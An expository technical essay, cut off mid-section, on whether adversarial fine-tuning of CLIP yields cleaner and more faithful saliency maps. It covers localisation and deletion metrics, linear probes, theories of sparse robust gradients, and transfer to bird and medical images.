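# Whether improved explanations of image models carry over to new kinds of images and to linear probes

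## Saliency maps, linear probes and what it means to rely on a feature

A saliency map is a heat map showing how much each pixel or region of a picture contributes to an image model's output. People use saliency maps to check what a classifier's answer depends on. If a model labels a photograph "goldfinch", the map should show whether the bird or the thistle behind it produced the label. Many models give maps that look like noise. Researchers have found ways to make the maps cleaner with a little extra training, and they usually demonstrate the improvement on the same image collection they used for that training.

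In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, a widely used image model, for two more passes over ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Afterwards, the heat maps for ImageNet pictures showed recognisable objects instead of speckle. Suppose a bird-monitoring project uses the tuned model to tell species apart, or a clinic uses it to sort photographs of skin lesions. The maps may well look clean there too. To conclude from them that the model identifies the bird by its plumage, or judges the lesion by the lesion itself, we need the improvement to carry over to the new images and to any new classifier trained on top of the tuned model. We also need a clean map to be evidence of what the model's answer depends on, and it often isn't.

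### The encoder and the classifier on top of it

An encoder is the part of an image model that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both at OpenAI on 400 million captioned images. At each step, they took a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs and adjusted the encoders to make each image's embedding similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of the other captions. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

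A model trained this way can classify images for a task it has never trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a caption ("a photo of a goldfinch"), passes the captions through the text encoder, and picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the embedding of the image. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $t_c$ for the text embedding of class $c$, both scaled to length one. The class score is then

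$$s_c(x) = t_c^{\top} f(x).$$

Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's full labelled training set.

Someone who does have labelled images for the new task can train a linear probe instead. They freeze the encoder's weights, compute the embedding of every training image, and fit a linear classifier (usually logistic regression) to those embeddings:

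$$s_c(x) = w_c^{\top} f(x) + b_c.$$

This training fits only $w_c$ and $b_c$. The two formulas have the same form, but the class vector comes from a caption in one and from labelled examples in the other. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP matched, on average, a probe trained on four labelled images per class. Probes trained on the full training set usually did 10 to 25 points better than zero-shot CLIP.

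Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights inside $f$. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so both formulas use the new $f$ while the vectors $t_c$ stay the same. A probe still has to learn its own $w_c$. A cleaner zero-shot map does not guarantee a cleaner map for a probe, because weighting the same embedding differently can make the score depend on different pixels.

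### How to compute a simple gradient and a Grad-CAM map

The oldest of the maps in use here is the simple gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated with a linear model. If a class score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

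$$s_c(x) \approx g^{\top}x + b, \qquad g = \left.\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{k}\,|g_{ijk}|.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column and $k$ runs over the three colour channels, so each pixel gets the largest absolute value among its three derivatives. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. A high value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. It does not directly show the effect of a large change, such as painting the whole beak grey.

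Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A late layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of small grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each of which registers where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first work out how much each grid matters to the class by averaging the derivative of the score over the grid's $Z$ cells. They then add the grids up with those weights and set negative totals to zero:

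$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The cut at zero (the ReLU) keeps only regions that push the class score up. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covered 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 input. A Grad-CAM map therefore looks smoother than a simple gradient, partly for reasons unrelated to the model, and it cannot separate a small bird's eye from its bill.

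Many CLIP encoders, including the main one in Gong and colleagues' experiments, are vision transformers, which split the image into patches and have no such convolutional grids. Researchers instead apply Grad-CAM to a late layer of patch vectors, where it seems to work less well. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) found that it generally performed much worse than a method designed for transformers on four sets of medical images.

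### Localisation scores and deletion curves

Chung and colleagues warn that one can find both accurate and inaccurate saliency maps for every method they tried, depending on which images one selects. Because selected examples persuade easily, researchers also use localisation scores, which measure how much of a map falls on the labelled object, whose outline or box a person has drawn. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the outline, and the score for a dataset is the proportion of maps that score a hit. The energy share is the sum of the map's values inside the outline divided by the sum over the whole image. Mask overlap takes the region where the map's values exceed a threshold, then divides the area that this region shares with the outline by the total area that the two cover together.

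Take a map of nine cells, and let the object occupy the centre cell and the one to its right:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 2\\ 1 & 6 & 3\\ 2 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The peak, 6, is in the centre, so the map scores a hit. The values add up to 20 and those on the object add up to 9, so the energy share is 45%. If the top-left cell is raised from 2 to 7, the hit becomes a miss, but the energy share falls only to 9/25, or 36%. Mask overlap is sensitive to the threshold. On the original map, keeping cells of 3 or more gives a perfect overlap of 1, while keeping cells of 2 or more gives 2/6, or about 0.33.

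Each of these numbers needs to be compared with its chance level. A uniform map would put 2/9 of its energy, about 22%, on this object, and a random peak would hit it equally often. High scores are easier to get when the outlines are large. Chung and colleagues scored maps taken from transformer attention weights on endoscopy images of the junction between oesophagus and stomach, where the experts' boxes were big. A network trained from scratch got 98% hits but classified only 69% of the images correctly. A pretrained network got 88% hits with 85% accuracy. Scores can also be misleadingly high when objects tend to appear in the same place. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) cites evidence that a map of typical lesion locations can outscore trained classifiers on mammograms.

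Removal scores need no outline. For a deletion curve, the tester masks the most salient pixels first, then the next most salient, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map ranks the pixels that matter highest, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, a 2026 study of hand-sign images, deletion in Grad-CAM order gave an area of 0.081, against 0.211 for deletion in random order. Random order is a fairly weak baseline, since a map that highlighted the middle of every picture might beat it too. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) also mask the least salient patches first. With a good map, the probability should then stay high for as long as possible.

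Masking is the weak point of this method because a photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the image looks unfamiliar rather than because useful evidence is gone. Kibria and Lafond reduce this effect by filling the holes with the median pixel value of the training set, while Jaheen interpolates from neighbouring pixels. Remove-and-retrain, which takes more computation, trains new models on the masked images.

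### New images, new labels, new modalities

The bird project and the clinic both apply the tuned model to out-of-distribution images, but that term covers changes that have little in common. In the mildest case, the labels were already in the tuning data and only the appearance of the images differs, as when a model tuned on photographs of goldfinches is given sketches of them.

The bird project involves new labels. CUB-200, a common benchmark for fine-grained recognition (telling apart categories that look much alike), holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, many of which have no ImageNet class of their own. But some ImageNet bird categories may overlap with CUB's, as Kibria and Lafond point out, and the photographs also look much like ImageNet's. A map that covers the whole bird may therefore show only that the model still picks out birds, which are common in ImageNet. A bill or a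 wing bar is more likely to distinguish two sparrow species, and scoring whether a map highlights those parts requires the part locations that CUB also supplies.

X-rays and mammograms belong to a different imaging modality, in which another physical process produces the pixels and the thing to find may have no clear edge. The labels nearly always change too, so a test on medical images usually combines a shift in modality with a shift in labels, and a failure is hard to attribute to either. Ordinary photographs of skin lesions are an intermediate case between the bird images and the X-rays.

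In all these cases, "new" means new to the fine-tuning. CLIP's original 400 million captions surely included many bird species. How well CLIP learned from those captions varies a lot by subject. Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP beat a linear probe on ResNet-50 embeddings by more than 20 points on both cars and food, but lost to it by more than 10 on both flowers and aircraft. They call it "quite weak" at detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. If a tumour score barely separates tumours from healthy tissue, a clean saliency map of that score explains very little.

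### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

Plausibility is how sensible a map looks to a person. Localisation scores mostly put a number on it, since the outline records what a person thinks the model ought to use. Faithfulness is how correctly the map marks what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a strict version, under which a map must mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. Feature reliance is a property of the model and needs no map at all. It is the degree to which the output changes when someone changes a feature of the image and holds the rest fixed:

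$$R_j(x) = s_c(x) - s_c\big(x^{(j)}\big),$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the same image with feature $j$ altered.

Saliency maps can be plausible without being faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recounts a test by Adebayo and colleagues in which some saliency methods were insensitive to the model's parameters. If such a method traces the outline of a bird, and traces the same outline after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, the map is plausible but contains no information about what the network learned. Grad-CAM does better on this check, at least in the Bangla sign-language study, where its maps became nearly uniform once the last stage and the classifier had random weights.

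Selvaraju and colleagues report a less clear-cut case. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and "boxer", the dog's breed, about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still located the dog accurately, which they count as robustness. One could defend the map as correctly showing only which regions raise the "boxer" score at all, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it as an account of the network's decision.

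Faithful maps can expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used heat maps to examine why CLIP gave two pictures of garbage trucks similar embeddings. The maps highlighted a text logo in the corner of both pictures. A linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers inserted the logo into every test image. Because inserting the logo left the trucks unchanged, the drop showed that the classifier relied on the logo, which the maps alone could only suggest.

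A shortcut can lie within the object itself. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on search-engine photographs in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified female doctors and male nurses. Training on a more balanced set raised its accuracy on a balanced test set from 82% to 90%. The biased network's maps would still do very well in the pointing game if scored against an outline of the person, because a saliency map shows only location, and a legitimate feature and a shortcut can occupy the same location.

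Measuring reliance directly requires a control. Jaheen fills in the lesion on a mammogram from the surrounding tissue, records how far the malignancy score drops, and subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. He tests the saliency maps' faithfulness separately. Removing the most salient pixels first lowered the score more than removing the least salient first in 94% to 99% of images, but the peak of the Grad-CAM map hit the cancer in only 44% of dense breasts and 58% of the others. Passing the removal test is only weak evidence that a map is faithful. Still, when a map does track the score and misses the lesion, the fault is more likely in the classifier than in the map.

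When fine-tuning makes maps cleaner, the model may have come to depend on different features, or the maps may have changed while the dependence stayed the same. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) shows that the second can happen. It constructs two linear probes on one frozen encoder that give the same class probabilities for every image, so those probabilities rely on the same features to the same degree. It then scores the two probes' maps on grids of images from different classes, by the share of positive saliency that falls in the correct tile. One probe scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

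## Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP and why it cleans up gradient maps

Adversarial fine-tuning (AFT) changes the encoder, which Gairola and colleagues left frozen while changing only the probe. AFT's cleaner maps could reflect different features or only a cleaner gradient, and knowing what the training does to the gradient helps distinguish the two.

Adversarial training began as a defence against doctored images. An attacker can usually change a classifier's answer by adjusting every pixel by an amount too small to see. Gong and colleagues reduced a large CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 74.90% to zero by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255. The defence is to train the model on images altered in this way. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) credit Tsipras and colleagues with first noticing an unexpected side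 effect, which was that the gradients of models trained this way looked much more like the objects in the pictures.

### The inner search and the outer update

Each step of AFT has two parts. The inner part takes a photograph $x$ and searches for a small change $\delta$ that moves its embedding as far as possible from the one that the original CLIP gave it. The outer part then adjusts the encoder's weights so that the altered photograph gets an embedding close to the original one after all. Write $f_0$ for the original encoder, $f$ for the encoder in training, and $\bar f(x)$ for the average of $f(x+z)$ over random Gaussian noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The objective is

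$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \max_\delta\; \tfrac12\big\|\bar f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|^2 - h(\delta),$$

$$h(\delta)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\eta}{2\epsilon}\|\delta\|^2 & \text{if } |\delta_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for every } i\\[4pt] \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The function $h$ penalizes perturbations. Its infinite branch imposes a hard limit $\epsilon$ on the change to any pixel value, and its quadratic branch penalizes larger changes more within that limit. The objective doesn't use captions or labels, so fine-tuning can use any collection of images.

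In the main experiments, Gong and colleagues tuned a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, on ImageNet for two epochs with $\epsilon=4/255$ and $\sigma=\eta=1/255$. They ran the inner search with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the pixel values in the direction that raises the objective, then brings any value past the limit back to it. They drew one noise sample at each step instead of averaging over many noisy copies. The run took about 34 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

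Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) had already used most of this method in *Robust CLIP*. To protect chat models that use CLIP's image encoder, such as LLaVA, from manipulated pictures, they tuned CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs, with ten search steps and the same squared distance to the original embedding. Their method, FARE, also has the hard limit. AFT adds the Gaussian noise, the quadratic penalty and an argument that connects the search to saliency maps.

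### How the search penalises the gradient

The argument is easiest to follow in a version of the objective that uses a caption. Replace the distance between embeddings with the change in one class score, $t^\top \bar f(x+\delta)-t^\top f_0(x)$, where $t$ is the caption's embedding. Let $r$ be the value of this difference at $\delta=0$, and let $g$ be the gradient of $t^\top\bar f$ at $x$. For small $\delta$ the score moves by about $\delta^\top g$, so the squared term is roughly

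$$\tfrac12(r+\delta^\top g)^2=\tfrac12 r^2+r\,\delta^\top g+\tfrac12(\delta^\top g)^2 .$$

Gong and colleagues keep the first two terms. The first does not depend on $\delta$, so the inner search reduces to

$$\max_\delta\;\big[\delta^\top (r g)-h(\delta)\big]=h^*(r g).$$

The function $h^*$ is the convex conjugate of $h$, defined as the largest value that a linear function minus $h$ can reach. The outer update lowers the value the search finds, which to first order means lowering a penalty on the gradient $g$. This gradient is itself a kind of saliency map. The SmoothGrad method computes it by averaging the gradient of the score over noisy copies of the image.

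To find the form of the penalty, we can treat each pixel value separately, because $h$ adds up over them. If the weighted gradient at a pixel is $u$, the best perturbation is $\epsilon u/\eta$, cut off at $\pm\epsilon$. Substituting it back gives

$$h^*(u)=\epsilon\sum_i H(u_i),\qquad H(u)=\begin{cases}u^2/(2\eta) & |u|\le\eta\\ |u|-\eta/2 & |u|>\eta.\end{cases}$$

This is the Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear beyond the threshold $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, a weighted gradient of 0.05 adds a penalty of $0.05^2/0.2=0.0125$ and one of 0.5 adds $0.5-0.05=0.45$, each multiplied by $\epsilon$.

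In the linear range, the penalty works like an $\ell_1$ penalty, the sum of absolute values, which statisticians use to get sparse solutions. It pushes a value toward zero with constant strength as the value shrinks, so values that contribute little tend to go all the way to zero. Below the threshold, the push weakens, so many small gradients are penalized more lightly than one large gradient with the same total. For example, ten pixels at 0.05 receive a combined penalty of 0.125, while one pixel at 0.5 receives 0.45. The experiments used a much smaller threshold, about 0.004, so the lighter penalty applies to a narrower range of gradients.

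The factor $r$ complicates this, but only through its size $\omega=|r|$, because $h$ is the same for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. Here $\omega$ is the gap between the class score under the smoothed new encoder and the score under the original one. If the two scores agree, $\omega$ is zero and the first-order penalty vanishes, however noisy the gradient. Gong and colleagues add Gaussian noise to avoid getting stuck at the start of training, when the two encoders are identical and $\omega$ would otherwise be zero for every image. The penalty is then strongest for images whose scores the noise or earlier updates have shifted most. The factor also changes the effective threshold. With $\omega=0.1$, the raw gradient has to exceed about 0.04 before it reaches the linear range. The term they drop, $\tfrac12(\delta^\top g)^2$, also grows with the gradient but doesn't vanish with $\omega$, so large gradients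 are still penalized in practice even where the first-order penalty is zero.

They prove a bound on the error from the linear approximation. The relative difference between the best perturbation in the full problem and in the linear one is at most $5/(2\mu\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ measures how strongly $h$ curves. For the $h$ above, $\mu=\eta/\epsilon$. In the experiments, $\mu$ is 1/4 and $\sigma$ is 1/255, so the bound is about 650,000. A relative error bound has to be below 1 to be of much use. I think the derivation is a good reason to expect smaller and sparser gradients, but I would rely on the measurements to determine whether they appear.

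Tuning on images alone, without captions, further weakens the link between the training objective and the gradient maps. Because $t$ has length one, a class score cannot move more than the embedding does, so the image-only objective is an upper bound on the caption objective for every caption. The same expansion now yields a penalty on the embedding's sensitivity along the direction in which it has already drifted, which may not be the direction that matters for "goldfinch". Consistent with this, when Gong and colleagues tuned a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, on the COCO photograph collection, simple gradients scored 49.10% in the pointing game with captions and 28.88% with images alone. Grad-CAM did not benefit from captions (58.02% with them, 60.41% without), and tuning with captions lost more zero-shot accuracy.

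### Localisation on ImageNet before and after tuning

The main test uses 12,419 ImageNet photographs from 919 categories, and each photograph has an outline of the labelled object. The table gives Gong and colleagues' zero-shot scores for ViT-B/16 before and after AFT, in per cent. Grad-ECLIP is a more recent gradient-based method that Zhao and colleagues built specifically for CLIP's transformers.

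| Map | Pointing game | Energy share | Mask overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 25.77 → 71.15 | 31.32 → 53.98 | 2.16 → 4.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 51.00 → 73.98 | 43.71 → 63.76 | 16.19 → 19.39 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.61 → 87.40 | 60.54 → 62.77 | 25.70 → 27.97 |

The scores for simple gradients rise very sharply, probably from chance level. Thresholded simple gradients of the original model overlapped the object by only 2.16%, yet classified 65.51% of pixels correctly as object or background. An almost empty mask gets the background right and the object wrong, so objects must cover roughly a third of these pictures. The original model's hit rate of 25.77% and energy share of 31.32% are therefore no better than those of a random map. After tuning, the peak is usually on the object, but the overlap is still only 4.31%, as expected of a sparse map that marks a few points or edges.

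The Grad-ECLIP row limits what we can conclude from the other two. On the original, untuned CLIP, Grad-ECLIP already hit the object in 86.61% of images, well above the 71.15% that simple gradients reach after tuning. So the original model's scores already depended on the object region in a way that a suitable method could locate. Gong and colleagues conclude from the noisy simple gradients that the original CLIP relies on patterns obscure to human perception, and that the tuned model uses more interpretable concepts. That is hard to accept without a direct test of what each model relies on, because the noise may come from the simple gradient method itself.

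Another difficulty is that AFT trains on something very close to what the test measures. The objective penalises the gradient of the embedding with respect to the pixels, and the simple gradient is the same gradient weighted by a caption. A cleaner simple gradient is therefore partly just success at the training task, but only partly, because the penalty ignores location. Training could have left the remaining gradient on the sky or the grass, yet most of the peaks fell on the object. Still, the gains were 45 points for simple gradients, 23 for Grad-CAM and 0.8 for Grad-ECLIP, shrinking as the maps became less similar to the quantity in the objective and better to begin with.

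SmoothGrad on the original CLIP would be the fair baseline, because it needs no training and computes the same noise-averaged gradient that appears in the AFT penalty. If it raised the original 25.77% most of the way to 71.15%, there would be little reason to alter the encoder just to improve its maps. Gong and colleagues don't report this comparison. They focus on unprocessed gradients so that better maps reflect a better network rather than better processing. That is reasonable for comparing two networks, but someone who needs an explanation can change the method instead. Srinivas and colleagues also give some reason to expect SmoothGrad to help. They treat its sharper maps as an instance of the same phenomenon, since averaging over noise amounts to explaining a smoother and more robust version of the model.

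The paper compares AFT with FARE and finds a small advantage for AFT. Simple gradients hit the object in 33.19% of images after AFT and 30.06% after FARE, while Grad-CAM hits it in 74.31% and 70.05%. The paper does not state which encoder this comparison used, but it was probably the larger ViT-L/14, which Schlarmann and colleagues focused on, because 33.19% is far below the 71.15% for ViT-B/16. If so, the headline gain for simple gradients depends heavily on the encoder, and most of AFT's benefit comes from ordinary adversarial training rather than from the Huber penalty.

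Gong and colleagues also ran remove-and-retrain on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. New networks trained on the remaining pixels lost accuracy faster when the tuned model's maps were used to choose which pixels to delete. This is better evidence than localisation, but it concerns where the label information is in the images and doesn't show whether CLIP used the deleted pixels.

In a small user study, 20 people saw photographs with four unlabelled Grad-CAM maps each, one for the true class and three for other classes, and picked the one they thought was right. When the model had classified the photograph correctly, they picked the true-class map about as often with the original CLIP (73%) as with the tuned one (74%). When the model had misclassified it, they did so in 40% of cases with the original and 65% with the tuned model, compared with 25% for guessing. The size of this effect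 is very uncertain because there were only five misclassified photographs per model. The effect arose because the tuned model produced a clean, sensible map for the true class even when it predicted the wrong one. Such a map may help a person correct the model, but it does not explain the model's mistake. Participants also often simply chose the sparsest map.

Maps from the fine-tuned model are also more stable under noise. When Gong and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 9/255 to the image, Grad-CAM maps kept 98.55% structural similarity to the originals with AFT, against 70.58% without it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports experiments in which adversarial training made gradient maps sparser and more stable to changes in the input. But it could also worsen what the paper calls output-side stability, meaning that the maps changed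 noticeably under perturbations that didn't change the prediction. Adding smoothing of the network's internal feature maps reduced this problem and kept most of the sparsity.

### Concepts in single neurons

Some of the evidence doesn't use gradients. Gong and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect, a method for naming what a neuron responds to. They recorded a neuron's activation on every image in Broden, a collection covering objects, scenes, parts, materials and colours. They also used a pretrained CLIP to compute how well each of 20,000 common English words matched each image. The neuron's concept is the word whose pattern of matches is most similar to the neuron's pattern of activations, and its alignment score is how similar the two patterns are.

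Last-layer alignment scores rose after AFT in all three encoders tested, a ResNet-50 and two sizes of vision transformer, and rose more in the larger ones. The method overview lists 42 concept detectors before tuning and 159 after. These counts depend on the alignment threshold for counting a neuron as a detector, so the shift in the whole distribution of scores is more reliable evidence. Raising the perturbation limit improved alignment up to 4/255, but not beyond.

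The AFT objective does not involve neurons or words, so this gain is less circular than the one for simple gradients, and it suggests that the tuning reorganised something inside the encoder. But a neuron that fires for photographs matching "cat" might be responding to fur, whiskers or sofas, and the words are matched by another CLIP model, which may share the same associations. A classifier can also give a well-aligned neuron almost no weight, so a neuron's activation does not show that the classifier uses it.

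### Why robust models have clean gradients

AFT is one case of a general pattern, and researchers disagree about what causes it. Sparsity is the easiest part to explain. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They study a close relative of adversarial training, in the limit of many examples, many neurons and a shrinking perturbation limit. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible error, training then selects one that minimises

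$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of images and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures the complexity of the function. The $\ell_1$ norm appears because it is the dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits each pixel separately, and this is the same duality that produced the Huber penalty above. A limit on the total Euclidean ($\ell_2$) size of the perturbation would give a Euclidean penalty instead, which does not favour sparsity. Their experiments with deeper networks agree. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ training made gradients smaller and sparser, even at limits low enough to leave accuracy about the same. Additional tests with $\ell_2$ training showed no gain in sparsity.

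A sparse gradient map can still highlight the wrong pixels. Suppose a wing bar and a watermark both identify a species perfectly in the training photographs, and the wing bar changes one pixel by 0.2 while the watermark changes one by 0.8. To move the score by 1, a linear classifier needs a weight of 5 on the wing bar but only 1.25 on the watermark. The $\ell_1$ penalty therefore favours the watermark, and the resulting map would be sparse but highlight the watermark instead of the wing bar.

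Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, make the strongest case that the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlight informative pixels. To compute their DiffROAR score, they keep only the $k$ per cent of pixels with the largest gradients, train a new network on the masked images and record its accuracy. They repeat this with the $k$ per cent of pixels with the smallest gradients and subtract the second accuracy from the first. A random ranking scores zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40, which means the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. For adversarially trained networks, the score was positive and rose with the perturbation limit.

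DiffROAR has the same limitation as remove-and-retrain, so Shah and colleagues built images in which they knew which part determined the label. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks stacked in random order, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the label and one with a meaningless square pattern. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and almost none of their predictions changed when the researchers blanked out the meaningless block. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always on top, the ordinary networks' gradients also became clean. The researchers call the problem feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

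I find this experiment the most useful for interpreting AFT because both kinds of network relied on the digit and only their maps differed. Adversarial training made the map more faithful to the effect of removing a block, without a corresponding change in how much the network relied on that block. The result supports the link between robust gradients and discriminative features, but it undermines the inference that a cleaner map means the model relies on different features.

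For AFT there is a more specific reason to expect reliance on large features to stay much the same. The objective pulls the new embedding of every training image towards the original one. Suppose it succeeds to within a distance $\lambda$, both for an image and for a copy with a logo inserted. Each class score has then moved by at most $\lambda$, so the reliance on the logo, which is the difference between the two scores, has changed by at most $2\lambda$. The inner search doesn't change this, since a logo alters pixels by far more than 4/255. The limit is tight only if $\lambda$ is small, and Gong and colleagues don't report its value. Competing captions often get similar scores, so even a modest $\lambda$ could change some decisions. But if CLIP relied on a text logo before, as Kauffmann and colleagues found, the AFT objective doesn't train it to stop.

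Srinivas and colleagues offer a geometric account of why the gradients line up with objects. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, which they call the data manifold. A small change can run along this manifold, towards another plausible image, or off it, as random speckle does. For small Gaussian noise, the squared change in a model's output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so the share that comes from off-manifold noise is

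$$\rho=\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

If a model ignores off-manifold noise, its gradient must lie along the manifold, where changes look like parts of images. Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the model needs sensitivity along the manifold to tell classes apart, so it mainly loses sensitivity off the manifold. In AFT, the pull towards the original embeddings would preserve sensitivity along the manifold, as the labels do in ordinary training.

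Their measurements on CIFAR-10 mostly fit this explanation. As they strengthened the robustness penalty, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. When the penalty was too strong, both fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients stopped looking like objects. They acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training produces the off-manifold effect.

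An older account, which they attribute to Srinivas and Fleuret, ties gradient quality to an implicit density model. One can read a classifier's class scores as unnormalised log-probabilities of images, so that the gradient points towards images more typical of the class. On this view, a gradient might show a bird because the network encodes what birds look like, whether or not its decision uses those features. This is possible because adding the same function of the image to every class score changes every score's gradient but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The CIFAR-10 results can't decide between the two accounts, because Srinivas and colleagues measured gradient quality by resemblance to the gradient of a generative model's log-density, which both accounts would predict.

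They argue that the relevant manifold is a narrower signal manifold, which contains only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. To test this, they added an uninformative letter "A" to handwritten digits and put noise on either the digit or the letter. The ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the robust network was much less sensitive still. This supports their argument because a pure density model would not be expected to ignore the letter, which is as much a part of the images as the digit.

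If Srinivas and colleagues are right, clean gradients track whatever predicts the label, including shortcuts. They note that in a large and varied set of classes the background may correlate with the class, which may leave no uninformative part for the gradient to suppress. Their account is also local to the training images, since AFT searches for perturbations only around ImageNet photographs. Directions that are off-manifold there may not be off-manifold around a chest X-ray. Insensitivity to pixel-level speckle might well carry over to X-rays, since speckle is implausible in most photographs, but the account does not guarantee that the remaining gradient will fall on the lesion.

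## The fine-tuned CLIP on birds, medical images and labels outside ImageNet

Gong and colleagues claim that AFT's cleaner maps carry over to out-of-distribution data. As part of their evidence, they show simple gradients for several images from fine-grained and medical datasets. The encoder did not see these datasets during fine-tuning, and ImageNet has no classes for their labels. Gong and colleagues judge that the tuned model's maps still show meaningful patterns, but they give no localisation score and do not say how they chose the images. This is weak evidence, because Chung and colleagues found that every method they tried produces accurate maps for some selection of images. Gong and colleagues could have computed a score for birds, since CUB-200 supplies part locations.

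Other pictures in the paper use prompts such as "people", "infant" and "wine", and a few prompts describe actions or positions, such as "jump" and "upside down". Gong and colleagues report that CLIP's maps fail to distinguish "left" from "right". They also acknowledge that saliency maps mainly show that an object is present and show little about how things are arranged.

The additional medical pictures in the paper's appendix come from two encoders built for medicine, which Gong and colleagues tuned with AFT on medical images, so they are not evidence of transfer. MONET is a vision transformer trained on 105,550 skin images with descriptions from the medical literature, and GLoRIA is a ResNet-50 trained to match regions of chest X-rays with words in the radiologists' reports. They tuned MONET on the ISIC 2024 collection of skin lesions and GLoRIA on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays.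 The maps became much sparser and, in their view, more focused on lesions and abnormal areas, with a larger benefit for transformers than for convolutional networks, but they again report no scores.

These pictures suggest that a clinic could run AFT on its own unlabelled images, but they don't show that tuning on ImageNet improves maps of X-rays. Some of the X-ray labels are also poorly suited to saliency maps. Cardiomegaly, for example, means an enlarged heart, and a map that covers the heart cannot show whether the model used the heart's size.

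### How remove-and-retrain works

The only quantitative test of the maps outside ImageNet is remove-and-retrain (ROAR). *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. ROAR computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the most salient $k$ per cent of each image's pixels with the dataset's average colour. It then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures that network's accuracy on the altered test images. Repeating this for larger values of $k$ gives a curve of accuracy against $k$, and a steep early drop suggests a better map.

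Write $m_k(x)$ for the mask that is 1 on the removed pixels and 0 elsewhere, $c$ for the average colour, and $h_k$ for the new network. The curve plots

$$A_k=\Pr\big[h_k(\tilde x)=y\big],\qquad \tilde x=(1-m_k(x))\odot x+m_k(x)\odot c .$$

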